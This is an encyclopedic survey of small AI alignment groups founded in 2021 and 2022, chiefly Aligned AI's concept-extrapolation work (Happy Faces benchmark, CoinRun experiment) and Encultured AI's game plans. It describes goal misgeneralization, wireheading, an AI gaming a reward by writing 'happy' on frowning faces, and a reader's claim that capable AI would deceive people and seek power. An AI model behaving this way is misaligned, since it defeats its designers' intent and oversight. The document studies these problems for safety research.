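# Small AI alignment organizations founded in 2021 and 2022, and what became of them

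## The alignment field in 2021 and 2022, and why new groups formed

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system, especially a highly capable one, to pursue what its designers or users intend. The subject began as speculation about machines more intelligent than people. Its first institute was founded in 2000, and for most of the next two decades only a few research groups worked on it. In 2021 and 2022 researchers founded many new organizations. The smaller ones included Aligned AI, Encultured AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, the AI Objectives Institute, the Center for AI Safety and Apart Research. Their founders all thought the field lacked something important, but they differed on what: a theory of how values carry over to new situations, a place to test AI among people, work on cooperation between many AIs, or enough researchers.

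### What alignment means

Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. A very capable system can be misaligned. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large language model it released in 2020, on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, which is different from training it to help users. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of a user asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might bring up the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it treated the request as text from a web page and predicted how the page continued. InstructGPT, a retrained version, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures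 and sent them back for everyone to see.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the retraining. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the request, the rate of invented facts fell from 41% to 21%.

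Researchers disagreed about how much this success proved. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. The method also needs people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an August 2022 survey of the field, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland report that Leike saw this as the core difficulty, because an AI may one day do things that people cannot follow and so cannot judge. Larsen, who wrote most of the survey, thought that similar training at Anthropic made current models less obviously misaligned but did nothing to help align a future AI as capable as a person at most tasks. Anyone who shared that view had a reason to look for a different line of research.

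### Why the problem looked urgent

Earlier language models mostly did the one job they were trained to do, such as translation. GPT-3 could add numbers, summarise, answer questions and write essays, and users switched between these tasks by changing the instructions. Burden describes such models as the first to approach a general-purpose system. They were also in commercial use. In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its business customers, and its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described this as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product.

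AI progressed faster than forecasters had expected. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. They included MATH, a collection of contest mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams ranging from high school to professional level. The forecasters expected the best MMLU score to rise from 44% to 57% by June 2022, but it reached 68%. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt recalls that the true results lay at the far edge of what the forecasters had thought possible, and that he and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

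Longer-range forecasts moved in the same direction. In 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her median date was about 2050. By August 2022, she had moved it to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra wrote that very short forecasts had also become much more common on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, and in parts of the machine-learning community.

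These personal judgements varied widely, even between close collaborators. Larsen's median estimate was about ten years to human-level AI, with about a 70% risk of existential catastrophe from it. Lifland's median was 25 to 30 years, with a risk of about 45%. Either estimate made the work look urgent. Larsen also thought it about 80% likely that making the first such system safe would need more than a year of extra development, and a company in a race might not take that long.

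### How few people worked on it

Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on their survey and called it their best guess. The organizations it describes had not endorsed it, and several of its figures have question marks. They estimated that Aligned AI had 2 to 5 researchers, Encultured about 3 people, the Center for AI Safety 7 to 10 staff, and Conjecture, a London company that announced itself in April 2022, about 20. Together, the four had 32 to 38 people. The better-known organizations founded in those years were Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and Anthropic, which they estimated had about 35 technical staff.

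The survey's entries with usable numbers add up to roughly 250 people for the whole field. This total is imprecise because some entries count all staff and others only researchers, and a few projects overlap. The survey also has no entry for the AI Objectives Institute, the Prague group or Apart Research, and it mentions the Cooperative AI Foundation only in passing. Even twice as many people would have been few compared with the number working to make AI more powerful. By the same estimates, OpenAI alone had 100 researchers working on capabilities and 30 on alignment.

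The field's few researchers were also concentrated on a few approaches. The survey includes an assessment by Adam Gleave, a board member of the Fund for Alignment Research, another group founded in 2022. Gleave saw large teams working on a small range of approaches, chiefly training from human feedback and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Many other ideas each had only one to three people working on them and no institution to help them grow. Gleave thought that large laboratories had good reasons to concentrate on their own programs, but that valuable ideas were neglected as a result. Conjecture reached a similar conclusion because it saw no clearly promising approach, and it ran an incubator, Refine, for people with unusual ideas.

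Founders also argued that their own projects addressed neglected problems. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA* (2022), Stuart Armstrong wrote that carrying values from one context to another was a bottleneck for the field, and that both mainstream AI researchers and safety researchers had neglected it. The Cooperative AI Foundation made neglect a formal test for its grants, asking whether someone would do the research anyway. Such arguments are easy to make but hard for outsiders to check, since an idea may lack supporters because most experts think it will not work.

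### The legal forms open to a new group

The choice of legal form determined who could put money into a group and what they could expect in return.

A charity has no owners and is funded by donations and grants. It may sell services, but any surplus must go back into its mission, so it cannot offer investors a return or give its staff shares. In the United States, donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income once the tax authority has approved the charity, but approval can be slow. Luthien, a safety nonprofit, was still waiting for approval when it became a company, and complained that grant cycles moved more slowly than the market it hoped to shape (Luthien, 2026). The Cooperative AI Foundation chose to be a charity and announced itself in May 2021 with a large donation already promised.

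A fiscally sponsored project can accept tax-deductible gifts almost at once because an existing charity, the fiscal sponsor, receives and manages its money. The sponsor usually also keeps the project's accounts and often employs its staff, in return for a percentage of the income. The project is less independent, since the sponsor is legally responsible for the funds and has the final say on how the project spends them.

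A group inside a university has a similar arrangement with a much larger host. The university employs the researchers and receives their grants, often keeping a share for overheads. The group gains access to students and the standing of an academic post, but must follow the university's pay scales and hiring procedures.

A public benefit corporation, or benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose in addition to profit. It can sell shares, give staff equity and pay dividends, but its donors get no tax deduction. In Delaware, where many American startups register, the law requires directors to balance shareholders' returns against the stated purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but gives them wide discretion over how to do so. The EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes Aligned AI as a benefit corporation, and LessWrong's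 *Encultured AI (org)* describes Encultured as a public benefit corporation.

Opinions differ on how useful this legal form is. One commenter on *There should be more alignment-driven startups* recommended that every purpose-driven company adopt it, so that the wider duty is clear in law from the start. The commenter had watched several companies fail because the founders' personal goals clashed with their duties to investors. Weiss (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, argues that ordinary corporations already give managers most of the freedom they need to put the public interest first, and that unusual structures may deter capital and talent. If Weiss is right, a safety startup that chose this form gained less protection for its mission than the name suggests.

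### Who paid

A handful of funders supported most alignment work outside the large companies. Several had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good.

- Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gives away mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) put its resources at $20 billion, probably most of the money in the field, though causes such as global health drew on the same sum.
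- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mostly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, with the help of panels of advisers.
- The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors, and a small committee passes them on, largely as modest grants to individuals and young projects.
- The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and ended when the exchange collapsed that November.
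- The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019, became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*. It now operates as Macroscopic Ventures and both makes grants and invests in companies.

### The founding bets

| Group | Start | Legal form | Gap it meant to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Announced May 2021 | Charity | Research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people |
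| AI Objectives Institute | 2021 | Nonprofit | Scrutiny of the goals that AI systems and markets pursue |
| Aligned AI | February 2022 | Benefit corporation | A method for extending human values and concepts to new situations |
| Center for AI Safety | About March 2022 | Nonprofit | Interest in catastrophic risk among mainstream machine-learning researchers |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | 2022 | University group | A theory of agents made of other agents, and of systems that mix people and AIs |
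| Encultured AI | Announced August 2022 | Public benefit corporation | A game world in which to test AI among people |
| Apart Research | 2022 | Nonprofit | A quick way into the field for new researchers |

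## Aligned AI: extending human concepts to situations never seen in training

Aligned AI is a company in Oxford, England, that Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong launched in February 2022. They thought AI systems would go wrong mainly in situations their training had not covered. An AI system learns its goal from examples, and no set of examples covers everything the system will meet later. Gorman and Armstrong wanted a method for extending a system's learned concepts and goals to new settings in the way people would want. They first called this value extrapolation and later concept extrapolation.

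Armstrong had been a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University group that studied threats to human survival. Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman*, traces the company to a talk he gave while Gorman was living in San Francisco. He argued that an AI will draw wrong conclusions about what people want if it learns from their behavior alone. Gorman cared about the same problem, and the two began doing research together. At Aligned AI, she became chief executive and he chief technology officer.

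### The argument for concept extrapolation

Training examples fit many different goals. Armstrong gave Filan a small example in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of a podcast about AI safety research. Each training image shows a digit above a second copy of the same digit, with two zeros labeled "zero" and two ones labeled "one". A person sees two features that a classifier could rely on, the upper digit and the lower one, but the upper left curve of either zero would work just as well, as would many other fragments. Hundreds of rules fit the labels perfectly, and the labels provide no basis for choosing the one the designer intended.

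These rules agree during training but can disagree later. Given a zero above a one, the rule about the upper digit gives "zero" and the rule about the lower digit gives "one". Armstrong calls it model splintering when the features or concepts underlying a goal break down. The change can be trivial, such as a car appearing in a new color, or it can overturn an entire model of the world. Inertial mass made sense in Newtonian physics, but physicists had to redefine it once they found that light travels at the same speed for every observer. That concept had one clear successor, while the everyday concept of temperature had two: the quantity physicists measure and the sensation of heat. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes splintering as ubiquitous, because the world keeps changing.

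Splintering becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable, because a better model of the world and more ways to act on it both lead to situations that the AI's training never covered. Armstrong gave the example of an AI that is rewarded for pictures of smiling people, where every smiling picture also has the word "happy" on it. Once the system learns to edit the text, it can write "happy" across a frowning face, and nothing in its original reward data shows that this is a mistake. Armstrong connected the example to an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, who expects that at some point an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations much more easily than its goals.

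Armstrong concluded that solving value extrapolation is necessary for alignment and "almost sufficient". He thought it necessary because nobody can define human flourishing exactly enough to cover every future a powerful AI might bring about, so the AI will have to extend whatever definition it has. An AI that did this well could work from incomplete and imperfect information about what people want, which is why he thought solving the problem would be almost sufficient. It would also make older proposals workable, such as building AI that has only a small effect on the world. Researchers had trouble defining a small effect, but an AI that could extend the concept from examples would not need an exact definition.

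The claim of necessity is hard to dispute, since any AI that acts well in a new situation has in some sense extended its goals correctly, but the claim of near-sufficiency is more doubtful. In the 2022 survey of the field written with Lifland, Larsen liked that the approach addressed changes between training and use, one of the fundamental difficulties of alignment, but did not see how to combine it with deep learning. Developers train a neural network by rewarding certain behavior, not by writing in a goal, and the network may end up pursuing something other than what they rewarded. Even with a perfect account of how human goals extend to new situations, they would still need a way to make a network pursue those goals. Larsen thought the approach might suit a different design, in which one component contains an explicit goal and the rest of the system plans how to achieve it.

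Armstrong did not regard getting a system to adopt a goal as a separate problem from specifying the goal. He later wrote that how designers specify a goal affects how hard it is to get a system to adopt it. This is plausible, but it is a hope about future methods, and it implies that extrapolation alone is not enough.

Some readers of the founding announcement thought the idea was old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, had proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. One reader asked what progress there had been since. Armstrong replied that under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI works out how an idealized version of a person would think and derives values from that. He distrusted this because the idealization could drift to a bad endpoint. Concept extrapolation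 instead carries features over from one model of the world to another, and it can begin without any knowledge of human psychology.

The difference is clear for a system that sorts pictures but less clear for human values as a whole. The options Armstrong listed for Filan included idealizing people's feedback as they would idealize it themselves, and fitting their particular preferences to their views about what those preferences should be. Both reintroduce something close to Yudkowsky's idealized person.

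Another reader, who knew Armstrong's earlier work well, complained that the announcement hinted at a breakthrough without describing one. Armstrong said he was optimistic because the problem seemed central to alignment, so a single error elsewhere would not make progress on it worthless, and because he and his colleagues had already worked out some of the key concepts. Neither reason gave outsiders a result to check. The company's first public test came a few months later.

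### Generating possible goals and choosing among them

Aligned AI's method was to have a system first generate the goals that fit its training data, then choose safely among them. Larsen and Lifland explain this with a classifier that learns to tell lions from huskies. Every lion in its training images stands in a desert and every husky stands in snow, which means the classifier can score perfectly by recognizing either the animals or the backgrounds. Only a picture such as a husky on sand will show which it has learned. Ordinary training produces a single classifier, which may well be the wrong one. The company wanted training to produce both, so that the right one would be among the candidates.

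A complete list of candidate rules would be far too long, as the double digits show. Armstrong's team found that unlabeled images from the new setting can shorten it. If the system sees many images with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits. If it sees images in which the left and right halves of a digit no longer match, the useful distinction is between the halves. The system can learn from the new images which rules now give different answers, but not which rule is correct.

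Another option is to collect more pictures, including some of huskies on sand. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) considers this for a similar test with wolves and huskies. He writes that a well-trained image model would probably pass that test because it has already seen enough wolves and dogs in other places. The test images would then no longer be new to the model, so passing would be no evidence that it can handle new images.

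Armstrong described to Filan several ways to choose among candidate goals. The system can ask a person, which he called a stopgap for present-day systems and not a method for controlling an AI much more capable than people. It can act conservatively, by seeking outcomes acceptable under all the remaining goals. For example, most people could not say how many human lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but few of their possible answers lead to a world without art or people. Designers can also rule out goals of a known bad type. The main example is wireheading, in which a system takes control of the measure of its success instead of achieving the thing measured. Armstrong gave 40% odds that a formula exists to define wireheading clearly enough to exclude it.

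Armstrong thought that people worried too much about this choice, and that getting the right goal onto the AI's list of candidates was harder. If an AI is undecided, for example, between filling the world with videos of happy people and making actual people happy, most of the problem is already solved, because the right goal is on the list and a person can point to it.

Filan doubted that the list could be kept free of absurd candidates, because the world reaches a new state every day. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, the public record of Bitcoin transactions, is longer than it has ever been. A person's past behavior may fit wanting a high bank balance forever, but it also fits wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one after that. A conservative mixture of the two goals does not help, because they agree on nothing beyond that length.

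Armstrong replied that the conservative mixture was only a placeholder, and gave other reasons to dismiss the strange goal. He said that it is more complicated, that people's other values do not suddenly reverse, and that most people would say they do not want their values to reverse. When Filan asked how a programmer would put this into code, Armstrong suggested scoring each candidate on several such criteria and taking the best overall. He compared the difficulty to the problem of induction, in which past observations never strictly prove that the future will be similar, yet science still works. The comparison is limited because scientists can test a prediction against the world, and Armstrong himself stressed in 2026 that values have no equivalent test.

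### The Happy Faces benchmark

In 2022 Aligned AI turned the problem into a public benchmark. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces Happy Faces, a set of photographs of faces with a word written across each one. In the labeled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD", so a classifier trained on them might learn to recognize either the expression or the word. The unlabeled images include all four combinations of expression and word. An algorithm has to use both sets to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, without being told which unlabeled images have a word that doesn't match the expression.

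Once the algorithm has both classifiers, it needs only one answer from a person. It can show them an unsmiling face marked "HAPPY" and ask how to classify it. The answer shows whether the task is to classify facial expressions or the written words, so the person doesn't have to label each unfamiliar image separately.

The difficulty depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabeled images in which the face and the word conflict. When few images conflict, an algorithm has little evidence that there are two features to separate. Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, an existing algorithm that works best when about half of the images conflict. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 out of 1 at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they look, because an algorithm that doesn't separate the features can still reach 0.75 by getting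 the images without conflicts right and guessing on the rest. The company had also designed the test and had not yet published its winning method.

One commenter thought that the benchmark did not measure the ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, because an algorithm could sort the unlabeled images into four groups, match two of the groups to the labeled examples, and build both classifiers from the result. The commenter did not expect this approach to win, but it shows a limitation of the benchmark, whose designers had decided in advance that there were exactly two features to find. Armstrong similarly told Filan that the number two came from a human judgment about which features matter. An AI deployed in the world would not know how many different goals its training had conflated.

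The organizers also asked contestants not to give one classifier only the words and the other only the faces by cropping the images, because such cropping relies on the contestant's own knowledge of the features. The first commenter pointed out that a customer buying a safety product would want that kind of knowledge built in. Aligned AI replied that Happy Faces was a toy model of a monitoring tool. Engineers who knew their subject would build and train the main system, and the tool would help them notice when features that had gone together in training stopped doing so during use.

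### How anyone would know that it works

Classifying labeled photographs is very far from aligning a superhuman AI, and Armstrong said that the company did not plan to get there by solving harder and harder image problems. Images were the simplest case in which his team could develop a theory, and he would apply the theory to a powerful AI only if it was solid. He had already written a mathematical description of splintering, which treats each model of the world as a set of features with probabilities and measures how well one model translates into another. The description is general enough to cover any change of concepts, but it doesn't determine whether extrapolation will succeed. Armstrong could easily construct toy worlds in which it does and others in which it fails, and he thought that only experiments would show which of these human values resemble.

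After the company's launch, a commenter asked Armstrong how he would know that he had solved the problem. Armstrong first answered that he would understand the algorithm's internals and prove theorems about it, rather than rely on its behavior alone. When the commenter asked for criteria, Armstrong compared the question to asking NASA in 1968 how it would know that it had solved the Moon landing. He said NASA could point to the parts it had already solved, the laws of physics and its plans for likely problems, which together made success probable.

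Armstrong wanted value extrapolation to work wherever people could test it completely, and on the testable parts of harder problems. He also wanted strong theoretical arguments about extreme situations, a better general understanding of extrapolation, evidence that determined attempts to break the method had failed, and inspections of the AI's internals that matched the theory's predictions. The commenter replied that most alignment researchers already aim for most of these things. Only the theory would be new, the commenter said, and it might be as hard to find as a general explanation of how machine learning extends to new data. Armstrong agreed that the list was not very original. The company's published experiments meet only the easiest of these criteria, success in small settings where people already know the right answer.

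### The CoinRun experiment

In 2023 Aligned AI moved from pictures to an agent that plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. According to *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough* (Kahn, 2023), OpenAI created the game in 2018 to test how well agents cope with new levels. In 2021 other researchers noticed that they could also use it to test whether agents had learned the wrong goal. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it.

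This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new setting because that goal and the intended one both fitted its training. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) defines it with two reward functions, R, which the designers intend, and R′. An agent that maximizes R′ behaves almost exactly like one that maximizes R in training, but the two would behave differently in the new setting, where the trained agent acts like a maximizer of R′. In the CoinRun game, R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first touches the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when it first reaches the right-hand end.

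The team trained a standard agent for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right. It then tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline agent that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%, by running into it by chance. The standard agent's small advantage probably came from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it passed the coin and then kept jumping against the right-hand wall, with the coin in view behind it.

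The company's own agent used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. The procedure was as follows.

1. The agent trained on the original levels and recorded which situations brought a reward and which did not.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in other places, moving mainly to the right, and saved images from the first 50 timesteps of each. It received no reward there.
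3. ACE compared these images with the training records and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
4. A person looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and picked the correct one. This choice is one bit of information, the answer to a single either-or question.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 timesteps on levels with the coin in random places, using the chosen function as its reward.

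A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two candidates instead of having a human choose between them. The team also tested these agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Information about the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | 55.50% | |
| Standard | None | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent ACE | Images without rewards | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
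| ACE | Images without rewards, and one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

Armstrong and colleagues call this a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, a figure that compares the two agents' margins over the baseline. The ACE agent got the coin about a fifth more often than the standard agent, a difference of 12.57 percentage points. The agents' behavior is better evidence that the goal had changed. In the level where the standard agent stayed at the wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another, the standard agent would not go near monsters beyond the coin, while the ACE agent ran straight to the coin and finished the level before the monsters reached it.

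Kahn's article makes the system sound more independent than it was. It describes ACE as testing its hypotheses until one fits the new data, and does not mention that a person chose between them. Without that person, the success rate was 65%, not 72%. When Aligned AI announced the result, it said it also had methods for choosing the reward without human help and would describe them later. Armstrong told Kahn that the agent made good progress with half as many sample levels, and that the company wanted the agent to eventually find the right goal the first time it met something new.

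The experiment shows that an agent can recover the intended goal from levels in which it never receives a reward. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and it is unclear how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal. The team did not train a comparison agent on the true reward with the coin in random places. Such an agent would also have died in some levels, and its score would have shown how close ACE came to the best possible result. Some of ACE's gain may also come from practice, because it trained on the new kind of level for 100,000 timesteps and the standard agent did not. Outsiders could not easily settle these questions because the algorithm was proprietary.

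A simple game also removes most of the difficulty that Filan raised. CoinRun has few objects, the intended goal is easy to see in a picture, and ACE had to produce only two candidates, so a person could pick the right one at a glance. When people have to choose what an AI should do with a hospital or a government, the candidates may be numerous and hard to picture, and the people choosing may disagree.

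The result partly answers Larsen. The agent was a neural network trained with rewards, and after further training it pursued the goal that ACE had found. This worked because the new levels separated the coin from the right-hand end, so only an agent seeking the coin could do well. But the agent might have learned some other shortcut that happened to work in those levels, and the next unfamiliar setting would raise the same problem. Larsen's doubt was about systems far too complex for anyone to test in every setting that matters.

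One reader of the announcement thought that the most dangerous systems would not need ACE. The reader argued that an AI able to do science must already notice when two hypotheses fit its evidence equally well, and know how to test them or ask, while an AI that can't do this is not capable enough to be a great danger. Armstrong later gave the best reply, which is that an AI may know what people would consider best without doing it. He therefore wants extrapolation to be an explicit part of how a system sets its goals, and does not expect it to appear there from intelligence alone.

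### From alignment as a service to a new search for funding

The founders believed that spreading alignment methods mattered as much as inventing them, so they formed a company rather than leave their method in academic papers. They planned to have alignment in use throughout the world's software before anyone built an AI as capable as people, starting by selling "alignment as a service" for more limited systems. They expected businesses to pay for algorithms that do not immediately misbehave in new situations and that become cautious and ask for guidance when a case is unclear.

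Readers of the announcement liked the ambition but questioned the sales plan. One asked whether the company could already align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and at what price. Another advised it to hire people who knew how to sell and to offer a package that also dealt with bias and privacy, since businesses were already paying for help with those. A third worried that customers' immediate problems would distract the team from the dangers of much more capable AI.

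In the UK company register, Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* lists Aligned AI as an ordinary private limited company in the software business, incorporated on 13 December 2021, two months before its public launch. British law has no separate legal form for benefit corporations, but a company can write a public purpose into its own rules. Any protection for Aligned AI's mission would have had to come from such a provision.

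The company's known funding was small. Kahn reported in September 2023 that it had recently raised $730,000 from unnamed angel investors at a valuation of $24 million, which gave them about 3% of the company. Gorman said that a patent for ACE was pending, and suggested uses in robotics and in moderating social media, where an earlier version had done well on a test for detecting toxic language. A month earlier, she had told Lev-Ram that the company was getting more sales inquiries than it could handle, but neither article names a customer or gives any revenue.

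Some of the company's commercial work followed the advice about bias. Its products included faAIr and EquitAI, and in a statement in Silicon Canals' *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, the company mentioned an algorithm that ranks foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, by their gender bias. The ranking was easier to explain to customers than concept extrapolation, but it was further from the founders' original concern because it compares how biased models are and does not teach any model to extend its goals. The company recruited for business as well as research. Gorman told EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* that she was very pleased to have brought in Sophia Metz, the founder of a business called Meltdown.

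By 2025 Aligned AI was describing itself as an "AI fundamentals lab", in a notice the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2025) posted for the company's hackathon that March. Its research that year turned to language models, including a method in which one model screens the prompts people send to another and blocks the harmful ones. In November 2025 the company's Bluesky feed was still active and Gorman was chief executive. The feed covered work on "AI chaperones" that watch for unhealthy relationships between people and chatbots. Both projects add a second system to supervise the first, which is useful for products already on the market but differs from teaching the first system what its designers meant.

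Armstrong returned to the original idea in August 2026, under the name value generalization. He was looking for colleagues, critics and money to start a research program, preferably as a business but possibly as a nonprofit-style research organization. The program has three stages. An AI would first learn to recognize when a situation is new in a way that affects its values, and to stop. It would then learn to identify which values and concepts matter there, so it could ask a person a good question. Finally, it would learn to extend the values itself, with less and less help.

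Armstrong also argued that language models lack the human ability to hold on to a goal in a truly new situation, and probably will not develop it. Readers objected that AI systems keep getting better at tasks of this kind. He conceded that both sides could read the same progress as strong support for their view. His program does not depend on who is right, because he thinks the work becomes more urgent if AI learns to generalize without it.

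Armstrong was more cautious in 2026 than in 2022 about what success would bring. He described the best outcome as alignment "or a big step forwards towards it", and predicted that the research would also make AI more capable, because a system that can extend values to new situations can extend its other concepts too. He still thought it better to do the work early, while AI systems are weaker and easier to correct. He wrote that the case for it depends on a judgment that these many failures are one problem, and that the way to find out is to try. When Filan asked him in 2022 whether lessons from sorting faces would apply to a concept such as legal equality, he also said that the only way to find out was in practice.

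The company register still listed Aligned AI as active in spring 2024. It is unclear whether it was still in business at the end of 2026. Armstrong named the company's research as one of the foundations of his new program, but he was asking for money to start a new organization.

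## Encultured AI: a video game as a testing ground for AI

Andrew Critch and Nick Hay started Encultured AI, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, to build a video game where researchers could test AI systems among ordinary players. Aligned AI had tried its method on photographs and a simple game, where its designers already knew the right answers. Critch and Hay instead wanted large numbers of people to interact with an AI and judge it for themselves. Within about two years of announcing the game, they had turned to healthcare.

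Critch has a doctorate in algebraic geometry and previously worked as a stock trader. *Andrew Critch*, a profile from the alignment research training program MATS, also lists him as a co-founder of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research groups, and a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Hay co-wrote a 2016 paper on the values people share with other mammals. Longterm Wiki's *Andrew Critch* lists Critch as chief executive of Encultured from 2021. He took up the post full-time in spring 2022, and that August the company explained its plan in three online posts.

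### The benchmarks they thought were missing

In the first post, Encultured AI sorted areas of AI research by how much attention they received from people concerned with human extinction. Truthfulness, learning people's preferences, interpretability, and reliability in new situations already received some attention. Cooperation between people and AI was beginning to receive it, and so were ways for groups with conflicting values to share control of one AI system. The company hoped to support work on all of these, and its founders named two more areas that they thought safety researchers had barely studied.

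One area Critch and Hay wanted to test was care for living creatures, which differ from the abstract agents of AI theory. People have soft bodies, and their health can fail at the level of a cell, an organ, a relationship or a whole community. They wanted benchmarks that measured whether an AI could help at several of these levels at once. Living things also have many imperfect parts, so an AI cannot treat a person as the best possible solution to a simple problem.

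Living systems also maintain boundaries around the regions in which they function. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin and a home, a state has a territory, and a culture has taboo subjects. AI researchers often try to limit harm by having a system minimize its side effects, and Critch and Hay thought that respect for boundaries was often a more specific version of the same aim. But a robot can cross a boundary that matters to someone while changing almost nothing, for example by reading their diary and putting it back.

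The founders believed that the principles for respecting boundaries were simple enough to apply across species and scales. Part of their evidence came from the biologist Michael Levin, who studies the channels through which neighboring cells communicate. By opening and closing these channels, researchers can make genetically cancerous cells behave normally or make healthy cells form tumors, without changing any genes. Critch and Hay concluded that cancer depends closely on how cells manage their boundaries.

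Critch and Hay based their argument about human values on the work of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, who held that mammals of different species share many emotions because they have similar brain structures. They inferred that some important human values are simple enough for genes to encode, including emotional rules of thumb for managing boundaries between individuals, such as nurturance, playfulness, fear, anger and separation anxiety. If they were right, an AI would not have to learn every human value separately from each person's history. They also mentioned people who had learned to get along with lions and bees, but only as illustrations.

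The argument supports less than it seems to. Genes can encode fear compactly because they act within a developing animal that already has a body and a brain, and an AI has neither. The same emotions, such as anger, also lead animals to break boundaries. And they do not determine where a boundary lies, since walking into a neighbor's house without knocking is friendly in one place and rude in another.

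Culture was the other area Critch and Hay thought researchers had missed, and it covers some of this gap. People learn many of their values from those around them, especially in childhood, so the founders wanted to test AI in simulations of simplified human-like cultures, not only among separate agents. They thought an AI might acquire a culture much as people do. They also warned that an AI could change a culture by taking part in it, and that its developers should watch for this.

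One reader of the post gave the company a 90% chance of failing, though perhaps in a useful way. They thought the plan ignored the possibility that an AI would deceive people and seek power because both help with almost any goal. They also expected an AI more capable than people to care about human culture no more than people care about weaker animals. That comparison counts against the argument from mammalian emotion, because people share fear and separation anxiety with the animals they farm, and this has done little to make them respect those animals' boundaries. Shared emotions might help an AI understand people, but, as Armstrong pointed out about Aligned AI's work, an AI may know what people would want without doing it.

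### Why they chose a service, and then a game

The second post explained why the tests needed people. Encultured AI gave the example of testing whether an AI can align its values with another agent's, which is especially interesting when that agent is human. The founders first planned to pay participants and make the work pleasant, partly for the participants' sake and partly to keep their pay low. Then they had the idea of offering something that people valued for its own sake.

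A service also suits this kind of test because customers leave when they stop enjoying themselves, while paid subjects have a reason to sit through an unpleasant session. The company planned to tell its users about the experiments.

Critch and Hay compared six kinds of service on four criteria. They asked whether the company could follow market incentives as it grew and still serve its mission, and whether users would provide good data. They also asked whether progress in the field would calm or strain relations between powerful countries, and whether the service would allow tests of physical help.

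| Service | Safe to grow? | Good data? | Calming between countries? | Tests of physical help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Yes | Yes | Potentially | Yes, in simulation |
| Healthcare | Yes | Hard to get | Yes | Yes |
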